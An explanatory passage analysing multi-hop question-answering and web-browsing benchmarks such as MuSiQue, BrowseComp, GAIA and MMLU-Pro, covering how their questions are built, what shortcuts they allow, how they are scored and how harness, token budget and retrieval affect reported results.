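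In HotpotQA's distractor setting, XLNet, a large language model of the time, had an F1 of 71.9, but only 17.5 points of that depended on combining facts. A much simpler baseline got roughly as many points from combining facts, so most of the progress between the two models came from better use of shortcuts.

The test penalises a model that already knows one of the facts, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. This weakness matters more now than it did in 2020. A current model surely knows that the Cold War started in about 1947. If the Cold War paragraph were missing, the model could still reason correctly from that year to India, but the test would count this as disconnected reasoning.

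### MuSiQue and steps that depend on each other

Much the same group then tried to write questions without these shortcuts in *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021). They explain the problem using probability. Let p be the chance that a model gets any single step right, and r the chance that it gets the last step right without the answers to the earlier ones. If the steps are independent, a model that works through all k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, which is about 0.66 for p = 0.9 and four steps. A model that jumps to the last step succeeds with probability up to r, however many steps the question has. A model therefore does better by working through the steps only if r < pᵏ.

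To make r small, they built their questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets based on Wikipedia, including Natural Questions. Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a named entity that appears in the other. For instance, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. The joined question is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

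Then they filtered the pairs. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two questions, a₁ and a₂ their answers, C the paragraphs, and M a strong trained model. They kept a pair only if M failed in two ways:

M(q₁, no paragraphs) ≠ a₁
M(q₂ with a₁ removed, C) ≠ a₂

The first condition removes questions that the model can answer without reading. The second removes pairs where the model can answer the last step without the earlier answer. The Namibia example passes the second condition only if the model, given ten paragraphs, fails to answer "Who succeeded ___?" Only 26.5% of the candidate last steps passed. In practice, "≠" meant that two models' predictions had a low enough average overlap with the right answer.

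By linking the surviving pairs, Trivedi and colleagues made questions of two, three and four hops. Some are simple chains, and in others two separate facts feed into one later step. Crowd workers then turned each combination into a single question. The results are often contorted. One asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city, and describes the city only as the deathplace of "the mother of the woman who brought Louis XVI style to the court". (The woman is Marie Antoinette, her mother is Maria Theresa, the city is Vienna and the answer is 1805.)

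MuSiQue's final set has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractors come from the same pool as the supporting paragraphs of other questions, so a model can't recognise the useful ones by their style. The training questions share no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph with the test questions. A one-paragraph model had an F1 of only 32.0 on MuSiQue, but 59.2 on a version without the filter for disconnected pairs and 85.1 on a version with an ordinary random split into training and test questions.

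Trivedi and colleagues also made a larger version in which every question has an unanswerable twin. The twin has the same wording, but no paragraph contains the answer to one of its steps. A system gets no points for the pair if it misjudges whether either question can be answered. Otherwise it gets its score on the answerable one. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's score on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best multi-hop model's score fell from 52.3 to 34.8. In a check of 50 questions, a human reader agreed with the label "answerable" or "unanswerable" on 45.

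The filter is limited because it depends on M, a 2021 model. A current model may have learned in training the answer to a question that M could not answer without the paragraphs, since all the facts come from Wikipedia.

### 2WikiMultiHopQA and its evidence paths

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, had a program write the questions instead. It filled templates with facts from Wikidata, as PopQA does, and matched them to Wikipedia text. The dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions of four types:

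- Compositional questions chain two relations, as in "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"
- Inference questions combine two relations into one with a logical rule. For example, a father's father is a paternal grandfather, so the question can ask for the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter. There are 28 such rules.
- Comparison questions ask, for instance, which of two people was born first.
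- Bridge-comparison questions do both, as in "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?"

*ConRAG* (2026) explains that the wording of an inference question doesn't indicate the bridge entity. A question about someone's paternal grandfather doesn't mention the father, so the system has to infer that it needs to identify him.

For chained questions, the program checked that the article on the starting entity mentions the bridge entity but not the answer, and that the bridge entity's article mentions the answer. These mechanical checks sometimes fail. One Wikidata fact lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's husband, but the matching Wikipedia sentence only describes her as the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues tried to remove such cases but still found a mismatch in 8 of 100 sampled questions.

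Each question comes with its evidence path, the chain of Wikidata facts from the question to the answer. For the earl, the path is (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl) and (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl). Ho and colleagues ask systems to produce this path as well as the answer, because selecting supporting sentences, as in HotpotQA, does not test whether the system can identify how they connect. Their baseline had an F1 of 43.9 on answers and 65.3 on supporting sentences, but only 14.9 on evidence paths. The human upper bound on paths was 78.8 in a sample of 100 questions. Ho and colleagues suspect it was not higher because Wikidata gives many people several names and the reference path uses only one.

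The templates guarantee that a two-step path exists, but a model may not have to follow it. Trivedi and colleagues compared the three datasets using 20,000 training questions from each. The figures below are F1 scores.

| Test | HotpotQA, ten paragraphs | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Answers, from the paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
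| Supporting paragraphs, picked without the question | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Answers by disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Answers by people | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model could pick out the supporting paragraphs almost perfectly without seeing the question, which suggests that they look different from the distractors. MuSiQue does much better on all of these tests, but its score of 37.8 for disconnected reasoning is still well above zero. People also did worse on MuSiQue, so some of its difficulty may come from awkward questions.

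### The same system on all four datasets

Papers on retrieval systems often test them on these three datasets and on the 125 questions of Bamboogle. The table below gives exact-match scores, in per cent, from two such papers. Zhang and colleagues present ReasonRAG, a method that trains a model to search repeatedly. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents PyRAG, a system that splits a question into smaller ones and writes a short Python program that searches for each in turn, so that one answer can be used in the next search. All the models are Qwen2.5 versions with 7 billion or 72 billion parameters. "Standard retrieval" means one search and then an answer.

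| Tested by | Model size | Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Closed-book | 15.7 | 20.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Standard retrieval | 29.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 | 6.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | ReasonRAG | 38.4 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 12.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | 7B | Closed-book | 18.3 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 3.1 |
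| Shi and colleagues | 7B | Standard retrieval | 28.9 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 4.7 |
| Shi and colleagues | 7B | PyRAG | 34.0 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 11.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | 72B | Closed-book | 30.6 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| Shi and colleagues | 72B | Standard retrieval | 36.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Shi and colleagues | 72B | PyRAG | 52.0 | 44.4 | 45.5 | 16.9 |

With standard retrieval, the same 7B model from Zhang and colleagues answered 29.3% of HotpotQA questions but 6.7% of MuSiQue questions. The gap remained with their 72B model, which scored 36.8% and 10.6%. Part of the explanation is probably that HotpotQA lets models skip a hop and MuSiQue doesn't, but several other things differ as well.

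Of the 22.6-point gap between HotpotQA and MuSiQue, 13 points existed before any search, because the model scored 15.7% on HotpotQA and 2.7% on MuSiQue from what it already knew. The questions also differ in their number of hops. HotpotQA questions have two, whereas 1,165 of the 2,417 MuSiQue questions in this test have three or four. Zhang and colleagues retrieved three documents per search, so even a perfect single search could not supply all the evidence for a four-hop question.

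The corpus may also contribute to the gap. Zhang and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and added relevant content from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but they don't list MuSiQue. If some of MuSiQue's paragraphs come from other versions of Wikipedia, a search could fail because the text isn't there. But Shi and colleagues found a similar gap using a 2018 copy without such additions, so the added text can't be the main cause. Exact match is also a strict grading method, and people did somewhat worse on MuSiQue too.

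The gap also can't show whether the model failed to find the paragraphs or failed to connect them. Only an oracle run could separate the two.

With the 7B model, PyRAG, which searches repeatedly, beat standard retrieval by 5.1 points on HotpotQA, 14.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 25.5 on Bamboogle. The smaller gain on HotpotQA fits the evidence that a system can answer many of its questions without a second search that depends on the first. It doesn't prove it, because PyRAG also changes other things, such as retrying with more documents when it can't find an answer. Bamboogle is also so small that each question is worth 0.8 points and a score of about 40% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, so small differences between systems on it mean little.

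Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset and the model are the same. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with standard retrieval, the 7B model scored 29.4% in one paper and 18.9% in the other. The two teams used different retrievers and numbers of documents, but their closed-book scores, which don't depend on retrieval, also differ by 7.6 points, so differences in prompts or grading probably account for much of the gap. Guessing can also raise scores. About 31% of the answers in 2WikiMultiHopQA are "yes" or "no", split about evenly, so a program that always answered "yes" would get about 16% if the test questions have the same mix.

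### What is left when the paragraphs are supplied

Researchers sometimes choose the ten-paragraph setting because it avoids the search. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) uses it to test multi-hop reasoning "while putting aside the information retrieval part". MuSiQue was designed as a reading test, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses it that way, with the model answering from the supplied paragraphs. A MuSiQue score from that setup is a result on a different test from one that requires searching Wikipedia.

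In the Mother Love Bone example, a system that has to search must determine that it needs Andrew Wood's name, find it, and put it into a new query. If its first search fails, it has to detect the failure and try other words. When the model is given ten paragraphs, the one about Malfunkshun is already among them, so the model never has to write a query and can't fail because a search missed that paragraph. It only has to choose two of the ten paragraphs and connect them, and often it can avoid even that.

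A long context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, has the same effect on a larger scale. In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues chose XLNet to read ten paragraphs because it could take in more than 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models can now read a million tokens, or roughly 700,000 words. MuSiQue has 7,676 supporting paragraphs for all its questions, each 20 to 300 words long, which makes between 150,000 and 2.3 million words in total. A tester might therefore be able to put all of them, or at least a large part, into one prompt. The model would still have to find the right passages, which can be difficult in so much text, but it would not have to decide what to search for. All of Wikipedia is far too large for this, so the full-wiki setting still requires a search.

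MuSiQue pairs answerable questions with unanswerable versions, which test one skill that search requires even when the paragraphs are supplied. To score on a pair, the model has to notice that a fact is missing, and a search agent has to make the same judgement when it decides whether to search again.

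## What do web-browsing benchmarks such as BrowseComp measure?

A BrowseComp question gives several loose clues, each of which fits thousands of people, books or places, and the system has to search the live web for the one that fits them all. The question may not name anything to search for, whereas a HotpotQA question usually names a starting point for the search, such as the band Mother Love Bone.

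### Starting from the answer

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper that presents a later search benchmark, annotators wrote each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions by starting with a known fact and adding clues until that fact was the only solution. Because they start from the answer, annotators can write questions that they could not answer themselves.

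The annotators also had to check that each question was hard enough:

- Up to five simple searches should not reveal the answer.
- Strong models of the time, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's Deep Research agent, should fail.
- If another person found the answer within ten minutes, the annotator revised the question to make it harder.

These checks show that an answer is hard to find, but not that it is the only correct one. To confirm that, an annotator would have to rule out everything else on the web. Chen and colleagues found questions with more than one valid answer when they built BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed corpus. Another question asked for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the writer and the actor were different people with the same name.

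Chen and colleagues also removed 42 questions that ask for distances on Google Maps, because a collection of web pages can't answer them. These questions mostly test whether a system can use a map service.

*LiveBrowseComp*, whose 335 questions follow the same pattern, partly addresses the problem that a question may have more than one correct answer. Several language models propose alternative answers, and people check each one against the clues. This misses any correct alternative that the models don't propose.

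BrowseComp is hard for people too. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that annotators who could use only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

### An invented question with four clues

Suppose a question asks for the author who trained as a vet, published a first book in the 1970s, came from a port and had a brother or sister who competed at the Olympics. Suppose also that the web has information on a million authors, and that the clues divide them up as follows (the numbers are invented):

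| Clue | Authors who fit | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as a vet | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| First book in the 1970s | 20,000 | 2% |
| Came from a port | 100,000 | 10% |
| Sibling competed at the Olympics | 2,000 | 0.2% |

If the clues are independent of each other, the number of authors who would fit all four by chance is

1,000,000 × 0.004 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.016

There is only about a 1 in 60 chance that the question has a second answer, although the most specific clue alone leaves 2,000 candidates.

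Few web pages list authors by their siblings' sporting careers, so the Olympic clue is a bad place to start even though it leaves the fewest candidates. Searching for vets who wrote books is much easier, and adding the decade cuts the 4,000 vets to about 80. Biographies usually give a birthplace near the top, so the system can quickly check all 80, keep the eight or so authors from ports, and look into only their families. These questions are hard to solve because the search takes many steps, but they are easy to mark because checking an answer takes only four facts about one person.

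A model may suggest James Herriot, the Yorkshire vet, before it has searched. Herriot's first book came out in 1970 and he came from the port of Sunderland, so he fits three of the clues. But he was an only child, which doesn't fit the fourth. About eight authors would fit the first three clues by chance, so matching them is weak evidence and the model has to keep looking.

This example shows most of the reasoning that BrowseComp tests. The system has to choose which clue to search for first and which to use to eliminate candidates, keep track of what it has ruled out, and stop only when every clue fits. Search-loop demand is high because each search depends on the results of earlier ones.

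Models often guess a candidate answer and then check it, which is a sensible strategy. *LiveBrowseComp* finds that, for every model it examines, the main information in more than half of the search queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning and not in a page it had retrieved. A model that knows of more possible candidates will therefore do better, even if it is no better at searching.

Some browsing questions also have chains like those in HotpotQA, where a system must find one thing before it can search for the next. Of the 300 questions in *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean web-browsing benchmark, 160 are of this type, and the other 140 require a system to find an answer that fits several independent clues. Every question has at least four steps or clues.

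The everyday task closest to BrowseComp is probably identifying a half-remembered book or film. The benchmark leaves out a lot of what people mean by research. It doesn't test long derivations, because no single step is intellectually difficult, or writing, because the answer is a name or another short fact. Annotators also chose settled facts as answers, so a system rarely has to decide which of two conflicting sources to believe.

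### How search agents fail

*From Crawled to Published* (2025), a paper about web publishing for AI systems, tested a web-search agent on questions from BrowseComp-Plus. When the agent had to search, it answered 38% correctly and failed on 63 questions. In 33 of these failures, it found nothing that met every clue and declined to answer. In most of the others, it gave an answer that met only some of the clues. *K-BrowseComp* lists this mistake as a failure type called "constraint-tracking failure".

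Letting an agent search for longer does not necessarily help. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) tested a plain search agent, built on the model Qwen3.8-Flash, on 128 BrowseComp-Plus questions with limits of 10 to 50 decisions. Its success rate stayed between 31% and 39%, while the text it was handling at the last step grew from about 32,000 to 142,000 tokens.

An agent that also controlled how it processed its candidates scored 12 to 13 points higher when allowed 30 or more decisions, and its last step used about 40% fewer tokens. With 128 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, and the test used only one model. Still, the result suggests that this agent struggled more with sorting through what it had found than with finding more.

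### Grading by a model judge

A language model judges BrowseComp answers. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) includes a version of the judge's prompt for BrowseComp-Plus. The judge receives the question, the system's response and the reference answer. It extracts the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one, explains whether the answer matches the reference, and ends with yes or no. A program then converts this verdict to a score of 1 or 0. The judge also records how confident the system was, but this does not affect the score.

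Judging a short answer is easy, so the choice of judge model makes little difference. *ContextBudget* (2026) reports that two judges, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, disagreed on fewer than 1% of answers under this procedure. But both judges use the same reference answer, so both will mark a correct answer wrong if the reference is mistaken.

This scoring rewards guessing even more than SimpleQA's F-score does, because a wrong name scores the same as "I could not find this person". The agent that declined 33 questions would have scored at least as well by guessing on all of them. BrowseComp therefore gives credit for stopping at the right candidate, but none for giving up when there isn't one.

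### Moving through one website: WebWalkerQA

*WebWalker* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebWalkerQA, a benchmark that gives a system a question and the home page of the website that contains the answer, so the system does not have to find the right site. The system can only click on links, and in the paper's experiments it could click at most 15 times. The 680 questions cover 1,373 pages from the official sites of conferences, other organisations, educational institutions and games. A program collected pages by following links, GPT-4o wrote questions from them, and people corrected the questions.

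Half of the questions need information from one page and half from two. Wu and colleagues set the difficulty by how far the pages are below the home page. Their best system used GPT-4o to choose links and a second agent to keep notes and decide when it had enough information to answer. GPT-4 judged 37.5% of the system's answers correct. Accuracy fell from 55% at the second level of a site to 30% at the fourth on one-page questions, and from 47.5% for the easiest group to 15.8% for the hardest on two-page questions.

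These scores are from January 2025, and current models would probably do much better. The drop in scores as depth increases better shows what the benchmark measures. A system has to predict from a link's label what it leads to, and turn back when it is wrong. It doesn't have to narrow down thousands of candidates, so a high WebWalkerQA score is weak evidence that a system would do well on BrowseComp.

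### Browsing mixed with other work: GAIA

The 466 questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) require a wider range of skills. They are meant to be simple for people to understand but take many steps to answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, which takes a search and a visit to the right page. Another shows a photograph of a tub of ice cream and asks how far its fat content is from the US federal standard, as given on Wikipedia. A third provides a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for total food sales, excluding drinks, which requires no web search.

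The questions have three difficulty levels, based roughly on how many steps and tools the annotators needed. One question from the hardest level starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. A system must identify the astronaut who looks smaller, find the other members of their training group, work out which of them spent the least time in space, and give that time in minutes.

GAIA answers are short, and the prompt specifies their format, so a program can mark them by near-exact match without a model judge. In 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. People took about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the hardest. On BrowseComp, by contrast, annotators failed most questions after hours of work, while the best agents now solve most of the benchmark's questions.

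A total GAIA score is a weak measure of retrieval alone. A system that searches well but can't read photographs may score the same as one that reads photographs well but searches badly. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that a system can often reach an answer in several ways, including by remembering a fact that another system would have to look up.

### Unreliable search results: SealQA

SealQA tests how well a model weighs evidence, which BrowseComp mostly doesn't test. Its questions lead to conflicting or unhelpful search results, and the benchmark labels each one by whether a search returns a mixture of right and misleading answers or no right answer at all. Some questions have a false premise, and others have answers that change over time.

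The core set has 111 questions. Pham and colleagues kept a question in it only if five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all failed it in 10 to 15 attempts, with and without browsing. A larger set of 254 questions adds hard ones that did not meet this criterion. A language model grades the answers, and its grades matched human grades on 98% of a sample of 100.

On the larger set, search lowered some models' accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 22.4% without search to 11.0% with it. GPT-5's rose from 37.8% to 63.8%, but Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and could not rule out that it had seen them.

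GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, whereas Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. DeepSeek-R1's fall therefore shows that bad documents can mislead it, as unhelpful paragraphs misled GPT-3 on PopQA, but not how well it would search if it could choose its own queries.

OpenAI's o3, with search, correctly answered 39.2% of the questions whose answers never change, but 17.2% of those whose answers usually change within a year. A page that was right last year can still rank highly in search results, so a system has to check when each source was written as well as what it says.

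### BrowseComp scores since 2025

Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. The 2025 figures in the table below come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a collection of published results. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. R&D World (2026) compiled the June figures from the developers' own documents. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a score in "agentic search" for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July.

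| System | Listed in | One agent, or not stated | Several agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | November 2025 | 49.7% | | Wizwand |
| OpenAI Deep Research | November 2025 | 51.5% | | Wizwand |
| GPT-5, high effort | November 2025 | 54.9% | | Wizwand |
| ChatGPT agent | November 2025 | 68.9% | | Wizwand |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 83.7% | 86.6% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 84.4% | | R&D World |
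| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 84.3% | 88.5% | R&D World |
| Claude Mythos Preview | June 2026 | 87.9% | | R&D World |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 88.0% | 93.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% | | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so their scores match except when one of Fable 5's safety filters passes the work to Opus 4.8 partway through.

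The Opus 5 figure of 90.8% is less certain than the others, because Anthropic uses the heading "agentic search" for BrowseComp and two other tests. BrowseComp is the most likely of the three. If the figure is a BrowseComp score, it is probably for a single agent, because Opus 5 ranks ahead of Fable 5, and 90.8% beats Fable 5's single-agent score but not its multi-agent score. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has since described its newer model as "state-of-the-art" on browsing, so the record may already be higher.

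The released version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered about half of the questions, even though annotators were supposed to keep only those the agent had failed. The released version may have been better than the one used for screening, and a model can also fail a question on one try and solve it on another.

A system that scores 93.3% misses about 85 questions. Some of those probably have wrong or ambiguous reference answers, like the ones Chen and colleagues found, so BrowseComp can't separate the best systems much further. Harder sets have followed, including *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), which has 423 questions in several languages, and some questions require images. It compares runs of five models, each using its own provider's search. No run has a recorded correct answer for 244 of the questions (58%).

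Other benchmarks update the questions so that models can't already know the answers, or try to keep leaked BrowseComp answers out of the results. Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.6 include a small correction for such leaks.

### Tokens, agents and attempts

A BrowseComp score also depends on how much the system can read. If reading one page takes 5,000 tokens, a system limited to a million tokens can read about 200 pages. That is enough to check the 80 vets in the invented example, but checking all 4,000 would take 20 million tokens.

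Anthropic tested this with limits from one million to ten million tokens. Whenever the model's context reached 50,000 tokens, it summarised its work so far and continued. The model was also told its limit. Opus 4.6 did not reach its limit on most questions, but a higher limit helped substantially on very hard ones.

Opus 4.5 also gained from a higher limit, but the older Sonnet 4.5 did not. With the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5, so the newer model also used its tokens better. Readers need the token counts to tell whether a model scored higher because it searched better or because it read more.

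Using several agents also lets a system read more. In Anthropic's setup for Opus 4.6, one agent has no search tools and can only delegate to other agents, which each search with their own 200,000-token context window. This raised its score by 2.8 points. The table above shows gains of 4.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 5.3 for Mythos 5.

The one-agent and many-agent set-ups have different token limits, so these gains may not come from teamwork. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that the fair comparison is with the best single agent using the same total number of tokens. That total should include messages between agents, which use tokens both when one agent writes them and when another reads them.

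Runs with nearly the same score can differ greatly in cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the score and cost of each run on 165 GAIA questions. With the same harness, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% for about $666, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% (one fewer correct answer) for about $122. With a different harness, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% for $1,686, though the effort setting may also have differed.

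The harness affects BrowseComp scores too. Wizwand lists 40.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, while *LiveBrowseComp* reports 51.4% for a model of the same name. Developers also choose settings that suit their own models. Anthropic turned off extended reasoning for Opus 4.6 because the model scored better without it, and reported its best single-agent configuration. Choosing settings by their results on the same test tends to raise the score a little.

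The number of attempts allowed can even change the ranking. In *LiveBrowseComp*, MiniMax M2.5 leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro when the best of four attempts counts, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is slightly ahead on the average of the four, by 61.4% to 60.4%. The average is closer to what a user gets from asking once.

To compare models fairly, *LiveBrowseComp* runs 11 of them in one harness, with the same search and page-reading tools, at most 256,000 tokens of context and at most 250 steps. The models cannot summarise earlier work to free up context, which probably lowers their scores. On BrowseComp, their average scores range from 51.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 77.3% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0, with GPT-5.4 at 72.1%. These figures are better for comparing models than the higher scores in developers' own reports, which show what a model can do with a large budget and a harness built for it.

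## What does a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU-Pro measure when the model may search?

An MMLU-Pro question lists its answer among up to ten options, whereas the answer to a BrowseComp question has to be found on the web. The exam comes without documents, so a model can retrieve only when a tester adds a search agent such as Search-o1 or a fixed corpus such as CompactDS. Few exam questions have a page that states their answer, so the tester then has to work out what else the model could find.

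### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

The older exam, MMLU, covers 57 subjects and gives four options per question. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023, and most leading models were still at 86% to 87% more than a year later. Wang and colleagues suspected that the exam could no longer measure improvements in the models. Random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on average, many questions need only recall, and some have a wrong answer in the key or can't be answered at all.

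MMLU-Pro started with MMLU's 13,937 questions and dropped every one that more than four of eight small models, such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, got right. This removed 42% of the exam, including 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions, so the filter alone moved the exam away from recall.

MMLU-Pro then added problems from a science and engineering website and from two existing question sets, TheoremQA and SciBench. Many of the new problems had an answer but no options, so GPT-4-Turbo wrote three wrong ones. It then wrote six more wrong options for each question, bringing the total to ten options.

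Options that a model writes as wrong answers are sometimes correct. Experts checked the answers in MMLU-Pro and removed questions that didn't suit the format, such as proofs and problems that depend on a diagram. Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged options that might also be correct, and the experts removed those that were. They found 2,266 such cases. In the finished exam, 83% of the questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47.

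### What ten options do to guessing

A model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time on MMLU's four-option questions and 10% of the time on ten-option questions. Across MMLU-Pro, random guessing scores about 11%, because reviewers removed options from some questions.

Most models know some answers and guess the rest. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly otherwise, its expected score is

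S = k + (1 − k)/n

A model that can answer 40% of the questions and guesses the rest at random scores 55% on average with four options but 46% with ten. The formula k = (nS − 1)/(n − 1) estimates k, the fraction of questions the model could answer without guessing, from its score S and the number of options n. The correction also matters when a tester adds retrieval. If the documents let the model answer another 10% of the questions, its score rises by 7.5 points on a four-option exam and by 9 points on a ten-option one.

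The formula is a simplification, because a model can have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out all but two options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, whether the question had four options or ten. It can also try each option in an equation and keep the one that fits, without being able to derive it. A correct letter doesn't show which of these happened. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the marking program may even have picked the letter, since it chooses an option at random when it can't find a letter in the response.

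### Answering directly or step by step

Wang and colleagues ran five models on both exams. In one run the model answered immediately, and in the other it wrote out its reasoning first, a method called chain of thought. The scores are percentages.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, step by step | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
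| Phi-3-medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

Writing out the reasoning made little difference to MMLU scores or lowered them, but it helped every model on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o gained 19.1 points. MMLU-Pro therefore seems to have more questions that need intermediate steps. GPT-4o may not have gained on MMLU because it had little room to improve, but Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B had more than 30 points of room on MMLU and their scores still fell.

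These scores date from 2024, when GPT-4o was the best model Wang and colleagues tested, so they are more useful for comparing the two exams than for judging current models.

Experts also examined 120 questions that GPT-4o got wrong. They attributed 39% of the errors to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation. GPT-4o missed 27.4% of the exam, and 35% of that is about 10 points, so retrieval that supplied every missing fact might have raised its score from 73% to about 82%. A calculator might have added another 3 points. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and retrieving a good worked example could also have corrected some of the faulty reasoning.

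### What a useful document would be

Suppose an exam asks by what factor a spinning skater's kinetic energy changes when pulling in both arms cuts the skater's moment of inertia I by a third. The angular momentum L stays the same and the energy is L²/2I, so the energy increases by a factor of 1.5.

A retriever that matches topics will probably return pages about figure skating, which won't help. A definition of moment of inertia or a page with the formula would help. The most useful result might be a solved problem about a shrinking star, which has the same solution but doesn't mention a skater.

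*ReasonIR* (Shao, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same kinds of useful document: background knowledge, tutorials, and problems solved by a similar method. It attributes the difficulty of finding these documents to the way existing retrievers are trained. Retrievers usually learn from short factual questions, such as those in Natural Questions, which average 20 tokens. Documents that answer such questions tend to share their words or meaning.

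BRIGHT tests only the retriever. Its questions average 194 tokens and cover 12 subjects, including biology, economics and coding. The useful documents often have little surface similarity to the questions. BRIGHT's score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how high the useful documents rank among the first ten results. If only one document is useful, a retriever scores 100 for ranking it first, 50 for ranking it third and 0 for ranking it below tenth. BM25, a standard word-matching retriever, averages 14.8.

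Splitting a question into simpler ones, a common approach to multi-hop questions, doesn't work here either. When Shao and colleagues replaced each BRIGHT question with three shorter queries, the score of GRIT-7B, a strong retriever, fell from 20.4 to 17.3. It rose to 21.9 when GPT-4 instead wrote one long query, reasoning about what information would help and drafting an answer.

A long query of this kind helps because it can contain words that the question lacks. For the question about the skater, it would probably include "conservation of angular momentum". But a model that can write that phrase has already identified the principle and may not need the document. Retrieval is most useful to a model that can identify the principle but cannot recall the formula.

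### Training a retriever for reasoning questions

ReasonIR-8B is a retriever that Shao and colleagues built to find helpful documents from the question alone. They made its special training data in four steps:

1. Collect documents on subjects such as biology, mathematics and coding, and keep those that a classifier rates as educational.
2. Have a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a hard question that the document would help to solve. The question must make sense to someone who has never seen the document.
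3. In a separate request, have the model write a decoy, a document that looks relevant to the question but doesn't help.
4. Train the retriever to rank the real document above the decoy.

Let s(q, d) be the similarity that the retriever computes between a question q and a document d. Training raises the value of

exp(c·s(q, d⁺)) / Σ exp(c·s(q, d))

where d⁺ is the useful document, c is a constant, and the sum runs over d⁺, the decoy and documents that belong to other questions. The value approaches 1 as the useful document pulls ahead of all the others.

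Developers usually use as decoys documents that an existing retriever ranks highly but nobody has marked as relevant. Shao and colleagues found that this fails for reasoning questions because existing retrievers are too weak to produce good decoys, and some of the documents they pick would help answer the question.

The training set has 100,521 of these hard questions, 244,970 examples with queries of varying length, many very long, and another 1.4 million examples from public sets, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA. ReasonIR-8B scored 24.4 on BRIGHT with the original questions as queries. When Shao and colleagues replaced the hard questions with easy ones about documents chosen in the same way, the results were no better than when they left the hard questions out. The gain from the hard questions therefore seems to come from their difficulty and not from their subjects.

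Other researchers have changed the base model, the training data or the training objective, according to *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026). One difficulty is that many language models interpret each word using only the words before it. ReasonIR removes that restriction, and some other retrievers start from diffusion language models, which don't have it.

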